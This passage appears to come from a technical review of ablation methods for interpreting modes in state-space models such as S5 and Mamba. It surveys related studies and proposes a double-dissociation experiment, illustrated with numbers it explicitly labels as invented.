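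Normalisation can change how strongly the modes left after an ablation affect the rest of the network. Suppose two modes write 3 and 1 to two different channels, and the next operation divides both by their root mean square. The second channel comes out at 0.45 with both modes present and 1.41 without the first, so the second mode has about three times the influence even though it hasn't changed. Mamba-2 has such a normalisation right after the state-space output, and Bhattacharya notes that the exact error formula doesn't extend past it.

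The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on the measure. When Kousar and Zia fixed the write weights, read weights and step sizes of all six Mamba blocks at their averages, accuracy fell by 1.14 points, but the log-probability of the correct class rose by 0.11 nats on average. The model had become more confident, including on images it got wrong. A table of ablation effects on log-probability could therefore show an improvement where accuracy fell.

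### Deleting a mode may leave its information behind

If several modes store the same input and deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction, that doesn't show the network can do without that input.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found this problem with directions in the activations between layers. He trained small networks, including Mamba and Mamba-2, on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones so far (parity). A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, found a direction that encoded the answer. Deleting that direction lowered performance by at most 4.9% on parity and on a task of composing permutations. This small drop doesn't prove that the networks didn't use the direction, because a new probe trained after the deletion read the answer as well as before. In Mamba, the probe's accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

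Jiang then deleted one direction after another until new probes fell to chance or the limit of 100 directions was reached. For Mamba-2 on parity, this took 66 of 128 directions on average, and the network lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting random subspaces of the same size did not reduce accuracy. Results for Mamba varied widely between training runs. In one run, linear probes could no longer read the answer after 23 directions were deleted, yet the network still solved the task.

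Jiang's directions are not modes, but the same check is easy to apply to modes. After deleting a mode, one can train a new probe on the values stored in the remaining modes. If the probe still finds the information but the behaviour fails, later layers depended on reading the information from the deleted mode, even though other modes also held it.

### Lessons from single units in image networks

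Researchers had a similar debate about whether class-selective units are the important ones in image classifiers. These units respond much more to one class of image than to others. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted units one at a time and found that selective units were not more important. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, more selective units tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.428). This relationship came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones.

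Some effects did not show up in total accuracy, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that single units mattered for particular classes. As a control, the researchers randomly rotated the units to get an equal number of arbitrary directions and deleted those instead. Real units were more specialised for particular classes than the rotated directions, but their advantage in overall accuracy was small.

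Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, recount that deleting a unit doesn't always damage the class it responds to, and that gains in other classes can leave total accuracy unchanged. They also point out that deleting a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units, so they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they conclude that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes harms them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that deleting selective units does more damage in the first epochs than later.

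A trained S5 network might use one mode for one job even though another network could do the job without any such mode. Ablating the mode tests only whether the trained network uses it, not whether the job requires it.

### Ablations inside state-space models

*Decision S4* (2023), an early attempt to interpret single modes, plots how fast each state coordinate forgets and infers the range of past inputs that the coordinate can cover. It does not delete any modes, and it acknowledges that this analysis ignores the output weights.

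Nobody seems to have published a test of whether deleting individual modes from an S4D or S5 network breaks different behaviours, although a thorough search might find one. Lu and colleagues came closest by deleting each mode of an S5-based agent, but they measured only total accuracy on one task. Researchers studying Mamba have removed other parts of the network.

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) blocked information from passing between particular tokens. A Mamba layer's output at one token is a weighted sum over that token and the earlier ones, so the researchers could compute the weight linking any two tokens and set it to zero. They blocked each link in nine consecutive layers at a time, using 672 facts that all their models completed correctly, such as who owns Beats Music. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, blocking the link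 from the subject's name to the last token lowered the probability of the right answer when done in the later middle layers.

They then divided the channels by how slowly they forget. Blocking the link only in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fastest third had little or no effect. This is evidence that slow and fast memory have different roles in trained language models. But part of the difference follows from the definition, since a fast channel has forgotten most of the subject by the last token. Each channel in Mamba-1 also contains 16 modes, so blocking a channel does not isolate a single mode. The experiment did not include a random third of the channels for comparison. It also tested only factual recall, so it could not show one behaviour failing while another survives.

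Endy and colleagues also found that, in Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain this result, which is a reason not to interpret ablations too simply.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, removed smaller units one at a time. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, an analysis of the weights pointed to layer 20 as a bottleneck. They selected the 668 of its 768 "activation subspaces" that varied most with the step size, set each to zero in turn, and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. Zeroing any one of 435 subspaces lowered accuracy by at least 2%. Zeroing any one of another 155 changed accuracy by no more than 2% either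 way. By elimination, zeroing any one of the remaining 78 raised accuracy by 2% or more.

These subspaces do not seem to be modes. The model's main stream has 768 channels, so each subspace is probably one channel, which combines the output of many modes. The losses are also not evidence of separate functions. The 435 losses of at least 2% add up to more than 870%, so many of the same correct predictions must depend on many subspaces at once. In another test, the researchers disturbed the sensitive subspaces, and perplexity rose by between 46% and 475% on all nine types of fact they measured, such as capitals and record labels. This shows that the subspaces matter for facts, but not that any of them is specialised.

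Mohan and colleagues also multiplied the 435 subspaces by 5 and the 155 by 2. They report that this improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. For IFEval, a test of instruction following, they report a gain of 17.5% in the text, but a table of controls lists the model's accuracy after this treatment as 72.5%, the same as before. Even a reliable gain would show only that the subspaces influence the output, because amplifying a signal doesn't reveal what it encodes.

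An experiment by Kousar and Zia looks more like a selective failure. They gave a 130-million-parameter Mamba model random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The intact model predicted the repeat much better than the first copy, with a loss 5.81 nats lower. Fixing either the write weights B or the read weights C at their averages in all 24 layers reduced this benefit to less than 0.5 nats, and exact copying fell from 19% of tokens to none. The loss on the first copy hardly changed, but those tokens were random, so the model had no ability there to lose. Its loss of 12.75 nats was already worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens. And since all the modes in a layer depend on B and C, the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one mode.

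Finally, a retrieval failure may come from how the network selects what to store. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) traces Mamba's retrieval failures backwards from the output and finds that limited state size does not fully explain them and that the calibration of the selection gates is also critical. Deleting a mode in an early layer changes the inputs from which later layers compute their gates, so recall could fail even if the deleted mode never held the item.

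### A test that could decide

Li and Subramani (2026) provide a useful example in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, although they studied transformers. For each of six tasks in five language models, they identified a circuit, the set of components that mattered most for the task. They then removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on held-out questions from all six tasks. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus its average loss when the other tasks' circuits are removed. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the gap was 0.7 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For most tasks, the circuit mattered more than a random set of the same size, so without the cross-task comparison one might have concluded that each task had its own separate circuit. Circuits of single neurons were much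 more specific, but the neurons that recurred across a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit.

To build a similar table for modes, researchers could train an S5 network on several behaviours at once. The behaviours should need equally long memory, because the poles alone already separate a task that looks back 1,000 steps from one that looks back ten. Each sequence could, for example, begin with a cue that has a colour and a position, followed by 1,000 steps of noise and a question about the cue's colour or position. The network would also learn to judge whether two cues match in colour or in position. The researchers would choose groups of modes without using these matching tasks, then use the tasks to check predictions.

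With four layers of 64 modes, deleting each mode in turn takes 256 runs of the test set, and deleting every pair takes 32,640. Measured overlaps on real inputs would suggest which larger groups to delete together. Every removal would use both average and resampled values, and nobody would retrain the network. The invented numbers below show losses in percentage points that would support separable functions:

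| What the researchers remove | Recall colour | Recall position | Match colours (held out) | Match positions (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode group 1 | 38 | 2 | 31 | 3 |
| Mode group 2 | 1 | 35 | 2 | 29 |
| Random directions with the same energy | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Balanced directions with the same energy | 16 | 14 | 12 | 11 |

The losses have to dissociate in both directions, because a one-way result could just mean that one task is harder. Suppose both behaviours drew on one shared resource and each failed once too little of it remained. If deleting group 1 broke only colour and deleting group 2 broke only position, each deletion would have to leave more of the resource than the other, which is impossible.

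Control directions need care because a mixture of modes with different poles doesn't evolve on its own. Researchers can leave the recurrence alone and remove the direction only where the layer reads its state. They can scale all the modes to equal variance and rotate them at random, as in the image-network control. The output is still a sum of one term per new coordinate, and subtracting a term disturbs nothing else in the state. For a mode, this gives the same result as deleting it, so the comparison is fair. The same procedure works in balanced coordinates. To match energies, researchers could keep only directions whose removed output energy is within 20% of the mode group's, the tolerance Jiang used for the variance of his controls. They should also shuffle the channels to which each group writes, as Kousar and Zia did, to check whether the size of the disturbance alone causes the damage.

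Deleting each of 256 modes in turn and measuring four behaviours gives 1,024 results, about 51 of which would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The researchers would therefore have to correct for multiple comparisons and confirm the chosen groups on new sequences.

Modes would count as carrying separable functions if ablating one small group impaired one task much more than another, and ablating a second group did the reverse. This difference would have to be clearer than any produced by ablating random or balanced directions, and ablating each group would also have to impair the held-out matching tasks as predicted. The pattern should appear in most networks trained from different random seeds, although the groups may have different poles in each network.

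If removing any group of modes that hurt colour recall also hurt position recall in about the same proportion, that would count against separable functions. If removing balanced or random directions dissociated the two kinds of recall as clearly as removing modes did, the network would have separate functions, but single modes would not be their natural units. The result would be harder to interpret if removing small groups had no effect and accuracy fell only after large parts of a layer were gone. New probes on the remaining modes could then show whether many modes held copies of the same information, in which case no single mode would have a distinct function.
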